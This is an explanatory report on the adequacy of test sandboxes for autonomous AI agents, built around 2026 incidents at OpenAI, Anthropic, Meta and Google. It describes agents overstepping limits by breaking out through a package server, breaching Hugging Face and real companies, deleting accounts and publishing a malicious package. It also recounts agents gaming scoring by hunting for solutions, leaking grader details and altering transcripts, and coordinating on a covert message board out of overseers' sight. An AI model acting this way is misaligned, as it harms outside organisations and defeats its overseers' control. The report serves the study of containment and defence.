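# Whether pre-deployment test environments are adequate for autonomous AI agents

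## What is a pre-deployment test environment, and what would make it adequate?

Before an AI company releases a new model, the company and sometimes an outside evaluator test what the model can do. Some tests consist only of questions. In others, the testers give the model a computer, a set of tools and a job, such as repairing a program or breaking into a practice machine, and score the result. The test environment consists of the computers, network, tools, instructions and scoring program used in such a test. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses these tests to measure a model's underlying abilities and to design the protections it will need after release.

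A model that can run commands can also do damage, by accident or otherwise. Testers therefore put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to stop whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. In 2026, agents being tested at several organisations still reached real systems, and a debate began over whether the usual test environments are adequate.

### Why testing an agent means giving it a computer

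A language model alone only produces text. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. The model receives the task, its constraints and a list of tools. It writes some reasoning and then a tool call, a short piece of text that requests an action such as running a command or opening a web page. Software carries out the request and returns the output, including any error messages, and the model writes its next step. The loop stops when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost, which may take a few calls or thousands. The evaluation harness is the software that hosts the sandbox, tracks the run and handles the grading. The transcript is the record of the run,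 including the agent's written reasoning, its actions and their results.

A tester who wants to know whether such a system can repair a program has to let it run the program. Missing or faulty tools make the measurement unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and others in which adding a missing tool raised performance by more than 10%. Testers also can't easily list the necessary tools beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had this difficulty when it looked for a sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) describes existing products that could run Python code securely but cut the agent off from the internet or from its files. Some evaluations also test how agents deal with the outside world. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their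 evaluation environments?* (2026) mentions evaluations in which agents browse documentation, work with code repositories, or meet hostile content on the web so that testers can see how they respond.

One kind of security test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, which used 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions. The agent had ten attempts at each challenge, with a command line, a Python interpreter, and up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, and no limit on actions or time. A cyber range is a larger environment, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. Every test of this sort has a scope, meaning the systems and actions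 it permits, which includes attacking the practice machine but not the scoring program or a stranger's website.

### One package installation, step by step

An agent working on a spreadsheet might find that it lacks a charting library and try to install one. The action is harmless, but in the arrangement OpenAI used for its research until July 2026, and in others like it, the request involves the harness, the sandbox, a shared package server and the network boundary. Isolation has to hold at each of these points.

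The request starts as text from the model, which runs outside the sandbox. The harness picks up the tool call and sends the command in. Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations, works this way, and AISI considers it a security benefit that commands come only from outside. But output travels back out, and AISI acknowledged in 2025 that sandboxed agents might one day use it to attack Inspect's own code. AISI's current manual page for Inspect, *Sandboxing*, also warns that setting up a sandbox does not move the tools into it. Only the work that a tool explicitly sends to the sandbox runs there. The rest of a custom tool's code runs outside, as does a web-search tool, and can reach the internet regardless of the sandbox's network settings.

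The installer then runs in the sandbox. This is usually a container, a walled-off set of files and processes that shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. *Isolation Levels*, a manual page from METR, a research organisation that evaluates models for dangerous abilities, points out that code which takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it, and sandboxes on METR's platform share machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so an agent that took over that kernel would still have to break out of the virtual machine. METR also offers an intermediate option, a substitute kernel that runs as ordinary software and handles the agent's requests in place of the real one. None of METR's hardened options gives the agent a graphics processor, so a task that needs one has to run in an ordinary container.

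Limiting an agent's privileges inside the container is a weak defence, and AISI tells users to assume that a capable model may gain full administrator rights there. By default, Inspect also does not give a sandbox write access to folders on the host machine, because an agent with that access could loosen the settings for later runs.

To get the package itself, the installer on an ordinary laptop would contact a public registry. OpenAI instead kept an internal package server, a machine on its own network that supplies copies of public software, so that sandboxes needed no direct internet connection and installations worked more reliably. Many sandboxes share this server, and it can reach the outside, so the boundary holds only as long as the server does nothing for an agent except supply packages.

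Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a similar problem in one of its products. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the network rules correctly allowed traffic to a single approved address, but data leaked because that address also accepted file uploads to other people's accounts. Anthropic now treats approving a destination as granting access to every function reachable there. By that reasoning, an agent allowed to install software is also allowed to use whatever else the package server can do. In July 2026, agents got out of OpenAI's environment through flaws in such a server.

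The network boundary is the line between the testers' machines and everything beyond them. Outbound network rules, enforced outside the container, determine which destinations traffic can reach. At the stricter of METR's two levels, a sandbox starts with no internet access, and a tester can allow access only to named hosts, such as the two that serve Python packages. A task's own settings cannot grant access. If they request it when the tester has allowed none, the platform does not start the task. If the tester has named some hosts, that list replaces the task's own, and attempts to reach any other host fail during the run.

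AISI's Inspect also turns networking off by default when it writes the container settings itself. But a tester's custom settings file replaces those defaults entirely, and if the file omits the line that turns networking off, Docker, the container software, gives the sandbox outbound internet access. This misconfiguration leaves the environment more open than its operators believe. METR's refusal to start looks safer, although METR applies it only at the strict level and lets tasks choose their own network at the standard level.

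Finally, the package arrives and its code runs in the sandbox with whatever permissions the agent has there. Anthropic counts any such outside resource as two risks, because it can contain both harmful code and text that steers the agent. The output goes back to the model and adds a few lines to the transcript, and the agent draws its chart.

### The conventional arrangement

The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, which AISI released in August 2025, is a fair example of normal practice because much of the field uses it. AISI helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and the safety organisation Apollo Research adopt its sandboxes. The toolkit adds three options to Inspect. Docker Compose runs one or more containers and is easy to start with. Kubernetes manages larger sets of containers and starts or stops them as demand changes. Proxmox provides virtual machines for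 high-risk work.

A written protocol helps testers choose among these by looking separately at tooling (what the agent may call), host (how well the underlying machine is protected) and network (what the agent may contact). A technical lead and a senior person accountable for the risk are supposed to decide case by case. AISI followed this principle in its June 2026 engineering playbook, where the isolation layer matches containment to the risk of the work.

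The toolkit reflects AISI's view in August 2025 that accidental damage to infrastructure was the primary current concern. AISI was already running tests that deliberately invited agents to escape, but it listed defences against a model that attacks its sandbox unprompted as future research.

A "traditional" test environment is one in which testers set up the isolation once, allow little or no internet access, and sample the transcripts after the run. They sample largely because there is too much to read. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), an AISI team ran nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, ten times each, which produced 6,390 runs, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025) says that the institute most often reports average pass rates, which can hide important detail.

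Dubois and colleagues accept that nobody can read everything in a large set of runs, so they advise testers to pick out the runs most likely to show problems, such as those that succeeded in suspiciously few steps. Automated scanners help, but in the paper's own example a simple keyword search for refusals missed clear cases because models refuse in many different words. Scanners can also work during a run, though testers have traditionally used them mostly afterwards.

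The other two habits are less reliable than they sound. Setting up isolation once is enough only if the environment stays the same, and OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it does not, because several seemingly unrelated changes can add up over days or weeks to an unintended gap. Security testing was often an exception to the rule on internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that open internet access and disabled filters had been common practice in tests of the most advanced models.

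### Why testers switch the safeguards off

A released model comes with filters that block dangerous requests, standing instructions about how to behave, and monitors that review its actions. Capability tests often run without these safeguards. If a filter stops an agent halfway through a security exercise, the score reflects the filter, and the tester learns little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed it. Refusals have the same effect. Dubois and colleagues describe a capture-the-flag test in which scores were unexpectedly low, and the transcripts showed agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or giving up partway. AISI wants its test conditions to resemble those of a capable human attacker, and OpenAI wants to estimate the most that a model can do.

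That is a sensible reason, but it means the environment has to do more of the protecting. Anthropic describes its products' protections as overlapping. The environment limits what an agent can reach, while filters, instructions and training shape what it tends to do, so each can make up for a failure of the other. A capability test removes much of the protection that shapes behaviour. In preliminary experiments after its incident, OpenAI measured how often a model under a security evaluation compromised systems outside the task. The rate could fall to less than 1% of its level in the lighter research set-up when the model ran with the released product's instructions and surrounding software. These figures come from one company and one evaluation, and were collected after the incident, but an effect that large is hard to dismiss.

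With the safeguards off, the test environment has to provide all of the safety. Testers cannot rely on the model's own training, because one thing they are trying to find out is how the model behaves when nothing restrains it, and because OpenAI says that research runs often lack some of the safety training that released models get. AISI also concluded from its own tests that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries.

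### Three meanings of "adequate"

A security engineer who calls a test environment adequate probably means that it contains the agent. Containment includes everything that keeps the agent's effects within the intended boundary, such as isolation, network rules, monitoring and shutdown. By this standard, an environment fails when the agent changes something outside it that should not have changed.

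Someone deciding whether to release the model also needs the environment to reveal unauthorised behaviour while there is still time to act on it. METR says of its own platform that isolation bounds where the agent can go, "not what it does", and a score alone will not show what the agent did. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project; both get the same score. They also cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, which a tester would want to know about even if no real money moved.

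A customer cares whether the results hold in real use. The usual problem is that the test measures something narrower than the job. For example, Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software project maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed a well-known programming benchmark.

An environment can be adequate in one of these senses and inadequate in another. In July 2026 AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with internet access deliberately open, and in ten of the runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. No agent broke out of its virtual machine sandbox, but the environment still failed to contain the agents' effects because they could use the open connection. The environment did reveal behaviour that AISI had not anticipated, but only after general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI could not say whether the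 same models would act this way in ordinary use.

Cutting the connection would have protected those people but also hidden the behaviour. Tighter isolation can also make test results less reliable. When AISI tried to strip identifying details out of a sandbox, it noted that an agent can infer from the lack of detail that it is in a test. An agent that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use.

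## What happened when OpenAI's agents left a sealed test environment?

On 11 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing began running their own commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they got out through the package server that OpenAI had set up so that they would not need one. About 700 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI meant each to work alone.

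Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report, which covers April to late July. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied the agents' transcripts and messages, but did not examine the events of May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The figures for how many agents took part therefore come from outside research, while OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew and did, including the missed warnings. OpenAI has little reason to invent failures of its own, though it may have left some out.

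### The intended isolation

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. In each task, the agent is given a program with a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack and retrieve a flag. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and an internal research model of similar size. OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence and for working with other agents, and never planned to release it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it powered about 95% of the agents in the attack.

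OpenAI gave every run its own container and controlled the network separately. ExploitGym runs were allowed to use the network only to install packages from Artifactory, JFrog software that OpenAI hosted itself. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this a "highly isolated environment". Other work on the same research platform had looser rules, and some of it could read the web through a centrally controlled cache.

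The package server had its own route to the internet. Another weakness was that many runs shared one login, which let agents write files to the server as well as fetch packages from it.

### The warnings of May and June

The problem began during training, where OpenAI used the same kind of sandbox. OpenAI's earliest record of an agent writing an arbitrary file to the package server dates from 20 April. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent attacked the package server to get online and failed, but left a file behind. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note on the server asking any agent that found the file to upload it. From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

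By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them send requests to the outside through the server, partly by using information from the board. This gave them the internet access that OpenAI had withheld. On the same day, agents in an unrelated project used the web cache to reach Hugging Face. They found six access tokens that users had accidentally made public, and used them to create a repository and set up a relay for further web requests. OpenAI found no link between that episode and the July breach, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers more than six weeks later.

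In late May, an internal OpenAI team observed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not report taking any action in response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. According to that account, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, apparently the one behind most of the July attack. This model had access to the same package server and the messages earlier agents had left there.

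On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights by exploiting a flaw in how the server renewed logins. They created accounts for themselves and, over the following days, installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June because something was scanning the research network for open connections. The responders' diagnosis was largely right. They traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

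OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One plausible explanation is that the staff took the scan for normal test activity, because a hacking test sets off security alarms even when nothing is wrong. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the company's report contains almost no reasoning from its employees. That omission matters most here, because the responders had the relevant facts two weeks before the breach, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell why those facts did not seem serious enough.

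### A fix and a restart

The agents' traffic overwhelmed the package server late on 4 July. The outage set off another alert, and on 5 July responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas and the agents' add-ons. They concluded that someone had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline that day and kept its storage for investigation.

Over the next day, OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions, limited the kinds of request that agents could make and told JFrog about the flaw. It brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July, which also erased the message board. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July.

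These repairs dealt with a compromised server but not with the fact that agents had been cooperating and getting online for weeks. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in late May, and the on-call responders had seen it on 27 June.

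### About 1,200 agents on one message board

At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt server, about three hours after the earliest runs in the investigators' data began.

The message board returned the same day. Wijk and colleagues traced it to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. The agent found that the permission it needed to install software also let it create folders on the package server. It made test folders for several hours and then, at about 23:00, gave one a name that asked other agents for help. (OpenAI dates the new board to 16:01, probably because it counts from the first folder rather than the first message.) Agents that listed the server's contents saw the request and replied with folder names of their own. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A smaller board elsewhere on the server was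 already about five hours old, but the agent that started the main one did not know about it.

Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. To check for gaps in this data, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

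The numbers are more reliable than the descriptions of how the agents worked together. Simple text searches found most of the messages and transcripts. But many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught several errors in its work and expected there were others. They also warned that its summaries might make the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

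With that caution, the agents appear to have formed a loose organisation that grew quickly. Most of their discussion was about getting a passing score without solving the task. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer began giving out work and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results might help the others, and several crashed or ended their own runs this way.

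The agents also developed rules as they went. Some set up personal mailboxes, and others copied the practice. They used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop one another from interfering with shared files. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message.

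None of this worked consistently. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Wijk and colleagues still think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, however long it ran. For example, agents normally learn nothing about scoring, because their runs end when they submit an answer. Some arranged for details about the scoring program to reach the board once they had submitted, and other agents could then use them. The investigators could not tell how much the rest of the coordination helped and how much it hindered. By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scoring program, although some altered small parts of their own transcripts.

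### The breach of Hugging Face

On 9 July agents took control of a practice application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's own platform remained secure, but the application gave the agents a more convenient base outside OpenAI. The next day an agent found Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, all with permission to write to the site. The agents had turned to Hugging Face because it might hold solutions to the tasks or clues about the scoring.

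Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face's servers process files, causing one server to disclose its configuration, including internal credentials. Another agent reproduced the result and shared it, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. At 16:07 an agent used a different flaw in the same processing system to run commands on a server. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began quickly took part, some only briefly. They estimate that about 700 agents took part in total.

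In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level control across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging system. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but the change never went into use. The outside investigators relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for these technical details.

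The damage to Hugging Face's users seems to have been limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models or datasets on its site, and it checked that its published software was clean. It was still assessing at the time whether the agents had reached partner or customer data. OpenAI later updated its first statement to add that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack.

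Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs, because so many stopped together and none had discussed running out of budget. OpenAI's timeline records no decision to stop them. The remaining agents carried on until 13 July, when Hugging Face locked them out.

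### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

Agents also attacked OpenAI, which was testing them. OpenAI treats these attacks as separate from the Hugging Face breach and says they did not contribute to it. On 9 July, agents replaced a trusted piece of test software on the package server with their own version so that a target machine would load it. This would have let an agent complete its task, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded the replacement. On 13 July, agents used another unknown flaw to run code on the package server itself and stole the key the server used to approve administrator logins.

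The most serious part came on 19 July, when agents used a recent, publicly known kernel flaw to escape the package server's container and take over the host machine. They then moved through the connected systems. In a separate run, agents based on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access.

That day, agents gained full control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also created network entry points that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data or its products. Nobody has published an independent account of this part of the incident.

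### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face discovered the break-in through a monitoring system in which a language model sorts security alerts. It then used AI to work through more than 17,000 logged events. It tried commercial models first, but real attack commands triggered their safety filters, which blocked the work, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it said that an autonomous agent system had carried it out and that it did not know which model the system used.

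OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer wanting to know whether the attackers had reached any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to the package server at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents did much of the damage to OpenAI's systems, including reading the secrets and escaping from the container. An agent solved its assigned security task at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began.

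OpenAI connected its agents to the incident at Hugging Face on 20 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account during its investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

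OpenAI overstated its security team's role when it said in that disclosure that the team had discovered the activity internally. The team did detect an attack on OpenAI's systems, but this was six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and it identified the earlier breach only with Hugging Face's help.

### The assumptions that failed

OpenAI had assumed that an agent without a direct internet connection could not use the internet. On 9 July an agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the outside, but OpenAI's network rules blocked it. The agent then went through the package server, which had its own connection that any agent able to misuse the server's software could use. Repairing one flaw on 5 and 6 July could not solve this, because the software had other flaws. According to Willison (2026), *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*,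 JFrog's release notes had credited OpenAI with reporting eight separate vulnerabilities by late July.

The agents were even less well separated from one another, since they could communicate without exploiting a flaw. In May they used the login that OpenAI had given them. Wijk and colleagues point out that agents could already see traces of other agents' package installations before any messages were posted, and that, as they understand it, the product was not designed to keep its users' activity apart. Erasing the board did not give OpenAI a fresh start, because the internal model had gone through training while the earlier board and the route to the internet existed. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the model.

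OpenAI also relied on someone noticing a problem and stopping the run. Its staff did notice problems in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but the tests either continued or resumed within days. OpenAI had automated monitors that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate after improving its monitoring with the incident in mind. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June the responders let the run continue even though they understood much of what was happening.

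Stopping the agents took time even after OpenAI understood the danger. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the internal model and closely related models. It later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

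## What happened when tests thought to be offline were connected to the internet?

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests for agents that had reached the internet when they should not have. Within two days of starting, it found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. It found a fourth case in August. OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws to get online, but Anthropic's tests were already connected to the internet.

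Most of what follows comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) and a much longer assessment it released on 9 September. Anthropic is describing its own models' conduct, but it has published a transcript of the incident that worries it most and signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents.

### What the two firms thought they had set up

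Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several leading AI developers, built the environments for all four tests, which were capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic told the agent that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but did not list the systems in scope or limit where the agent could look for the flag. The models ran without safeguards but had their usual safety training. Each agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

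Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither firm noticed. Neither has published which setting was wrong. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Irregular and the AI developers had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, and that these evaluations typically had internet access. Irregular argues in its 14 August account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, that realistic tests sometimes need a controlled connection because real attackers use the internet. Irregular may have been running a kind of environment that often has internet access, while Anthropic was writing instructions for one that never does.

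Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a simpler explanation in November. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports him saying that the firm had not configured the isolation controls for these tests and that it fixed the problem the same day. He also mentioned time pressure. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations for a customer. The fix may well have been quick, but agents had been reaching the internet since at least January.

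The four agents also reached the internet in different ways. Opus 4.7 connected directly from its own container. Mythos 5 used credentials it found inside the exercise. The other two agents went through practice machines that had their own internet access. A tester who checked only the agent's own container could have missed the route in three of the four cases.

### Opus 4.7 and a real company with the target's name

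Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. Irregular had given the company a name that almost matched that of a real company with a live website. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions attacking the practice target without finding the user's name. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found the real company. It downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories, found secrets and deleted a user's account. It lost access when the site's servers stopped responding.

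Three other runs of the same test had the same outcome. Across the four runs, agents took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. In July, Anthropic described this as the most serious impact it had found.

In all four runs the agent wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. It generally assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the company had the right name and the agent could reach it from the exercise network. Security exercises often contain realistic details, and nothing in the instructions ruled the company out. But the agent hardly ever questioned whether it had permission, even while deleting a real person's account.

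### Mythos 5 and the package that ran on 15 real systems

The exercise for Claude Mythos 5 included a document with instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a software package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The agent decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it. Anthropic isn't sure whether the designers intended this solution, but considers it plausible. Publishing the package would have harmed nobody inside a sealed network with an imitation registry.

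The agent was on the real internet within about 30 actions and had settled on its plan by about the 70th. It needed an account to publish anything, and it spent most of the run trying to get one. It looked for a phone number to register with and tried, but failed, to find the money to pay for it. The package went online around the 1,400th action.

PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware, so the package probably never reached an ordinary user. However, one company's scanner leaked its login credentials, and the agent used them to get into that company's live database. The agent was preparing another package when its session timed out.

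Early in the run, the agent had written that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the registry must be simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It retracted that view in September after concluding that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

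The agent took more than 1,300 actions between forming the plan and carrying it out, which probably took several hours in a run of this length. During that time it was trying to register accounts with real companies from a test that was supposed to be offline. Someone watching the run could have stopped it long before the package appeared.

### The research model that scanned 9,000 targets

The third incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. While the model was working on its assigned target, the environment automatically shut down that machine at its 24-hour limit. The model went looking for the machine and ended up on the internet. It ran a long series of checks to find out whether this internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy.

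The agent then scanned roughly 9,000 targets. The machines that responded belonged to unrelated organisations, but the agent mistook them for practice targets set up for other contestants. It broke in using basic, well-known techniques, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. Around 470 actions after it started breaking into these machines, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

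In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested this was a sign that newer models behave better. It became less confident after replaying that moment many times, because the model usually continued.

### The early Opus 4.6 that tried to quit

The oldest incident, from January 2026, took Anthropic the longest to find. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The agent realised this and tried to end the task with a command, but it failed because of a second misconfiguration, in Anthropic's own evaluation harness. The agent tried to give up seven more times.

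In between, the agent explored its surroundings and found the same way out that the research model would later use. It got into an outside party's machine, where a password in a file gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, loosened the system's settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the agent used up its token budget.

Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the others, largely because the agent tried to stop. But it is at least as strong evidence of a flawed test environment, because a working exit would probably have ended the run before the agent reached anybody. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a penalty-free way to quit, the model always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

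The two cases also show how an ordinary fault in an exercise can become a containment problem. Both agents had internet access, and when their targets turned out to be dead, which a tester might regard as a wasted run, they looked for something else to attack.

### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after seeing transcripts in which Claude might have been online. By the next day, it had identified the first three incidents. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access, and six of them led to a break-in.

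On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incident dated from April, so an agent could break into a real company without anyone at the company, Irregular or Anthropic knowing for weeks or months. Testers evidently cannot rely on victims to tell them that a test environment is connected to the internet.

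The first search was also incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to look for the relevant transcripts missed another set of tests with internet access. Staff came across those tests in August while assembling material for METR, and found the January incident among them.

Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, which included many tests unrelated to security, training environments and the logs of subagents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic already knew about all four before this search, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the impression that it needed the scan to find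 them.

The result is somewhat reassuring because the scan covered far more than security tests and found the four known incidents. But four cases are not many for judging a search, and Claude was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models. Anthropic separately tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the agent's firm statements that everything was simulated. The result, as worded, also doesn't rule out less serious cases.

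### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular had been running similar tests for Anthropic's competitors. On 29 July it told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also got online during one of its capture-the-flag exercises. In its disclosure of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) describes the same pattern. The instructions ruled out internet access, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and the model exploited a basic weakness in the real website. It also found credentials and used them on that site. This incident was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face.

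Meta disclosed its own incident on 5 August. A spokesperson told CNN that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The model, Muse Spark 1.1, then exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. Meta later added that this happened in early July, before the model's release, and that the model had altered the database behind a website as well as gaining access to information. To investigate, the company's security staff went through over 10,000 records of what the model had done. In its first statement, Meta attributed the error to Irregular, whereas Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

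Google did not confirm its incidents until 18 September. Its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, during another Irregular exercise in which the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Sabin reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped each time after it identified the company as real. Irregular confirmed that the cause was the same.

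Several of these models seem to have attacked the same website. Irregular acknowledged that the incident with the matching name involved "a few" of its customers. During the Opus 4.7 runs, the agent found that the real company's system had user accounts whose names suggested a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had created them.

### Irregular's explanation

When Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) asked on 7 August whether other clients had had the same problem, an Irregular spokesperson replied that the firm could not go into further details. A week later Irregular published its own account, which focuses on the matching name. The firm normally checks that a fictional name does not belong to a real company, but the check missed this domain, which was not widely known. The agents' instructions contained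 the internal addresses where they should have found the practice target, and most runs stayed at those addresses.

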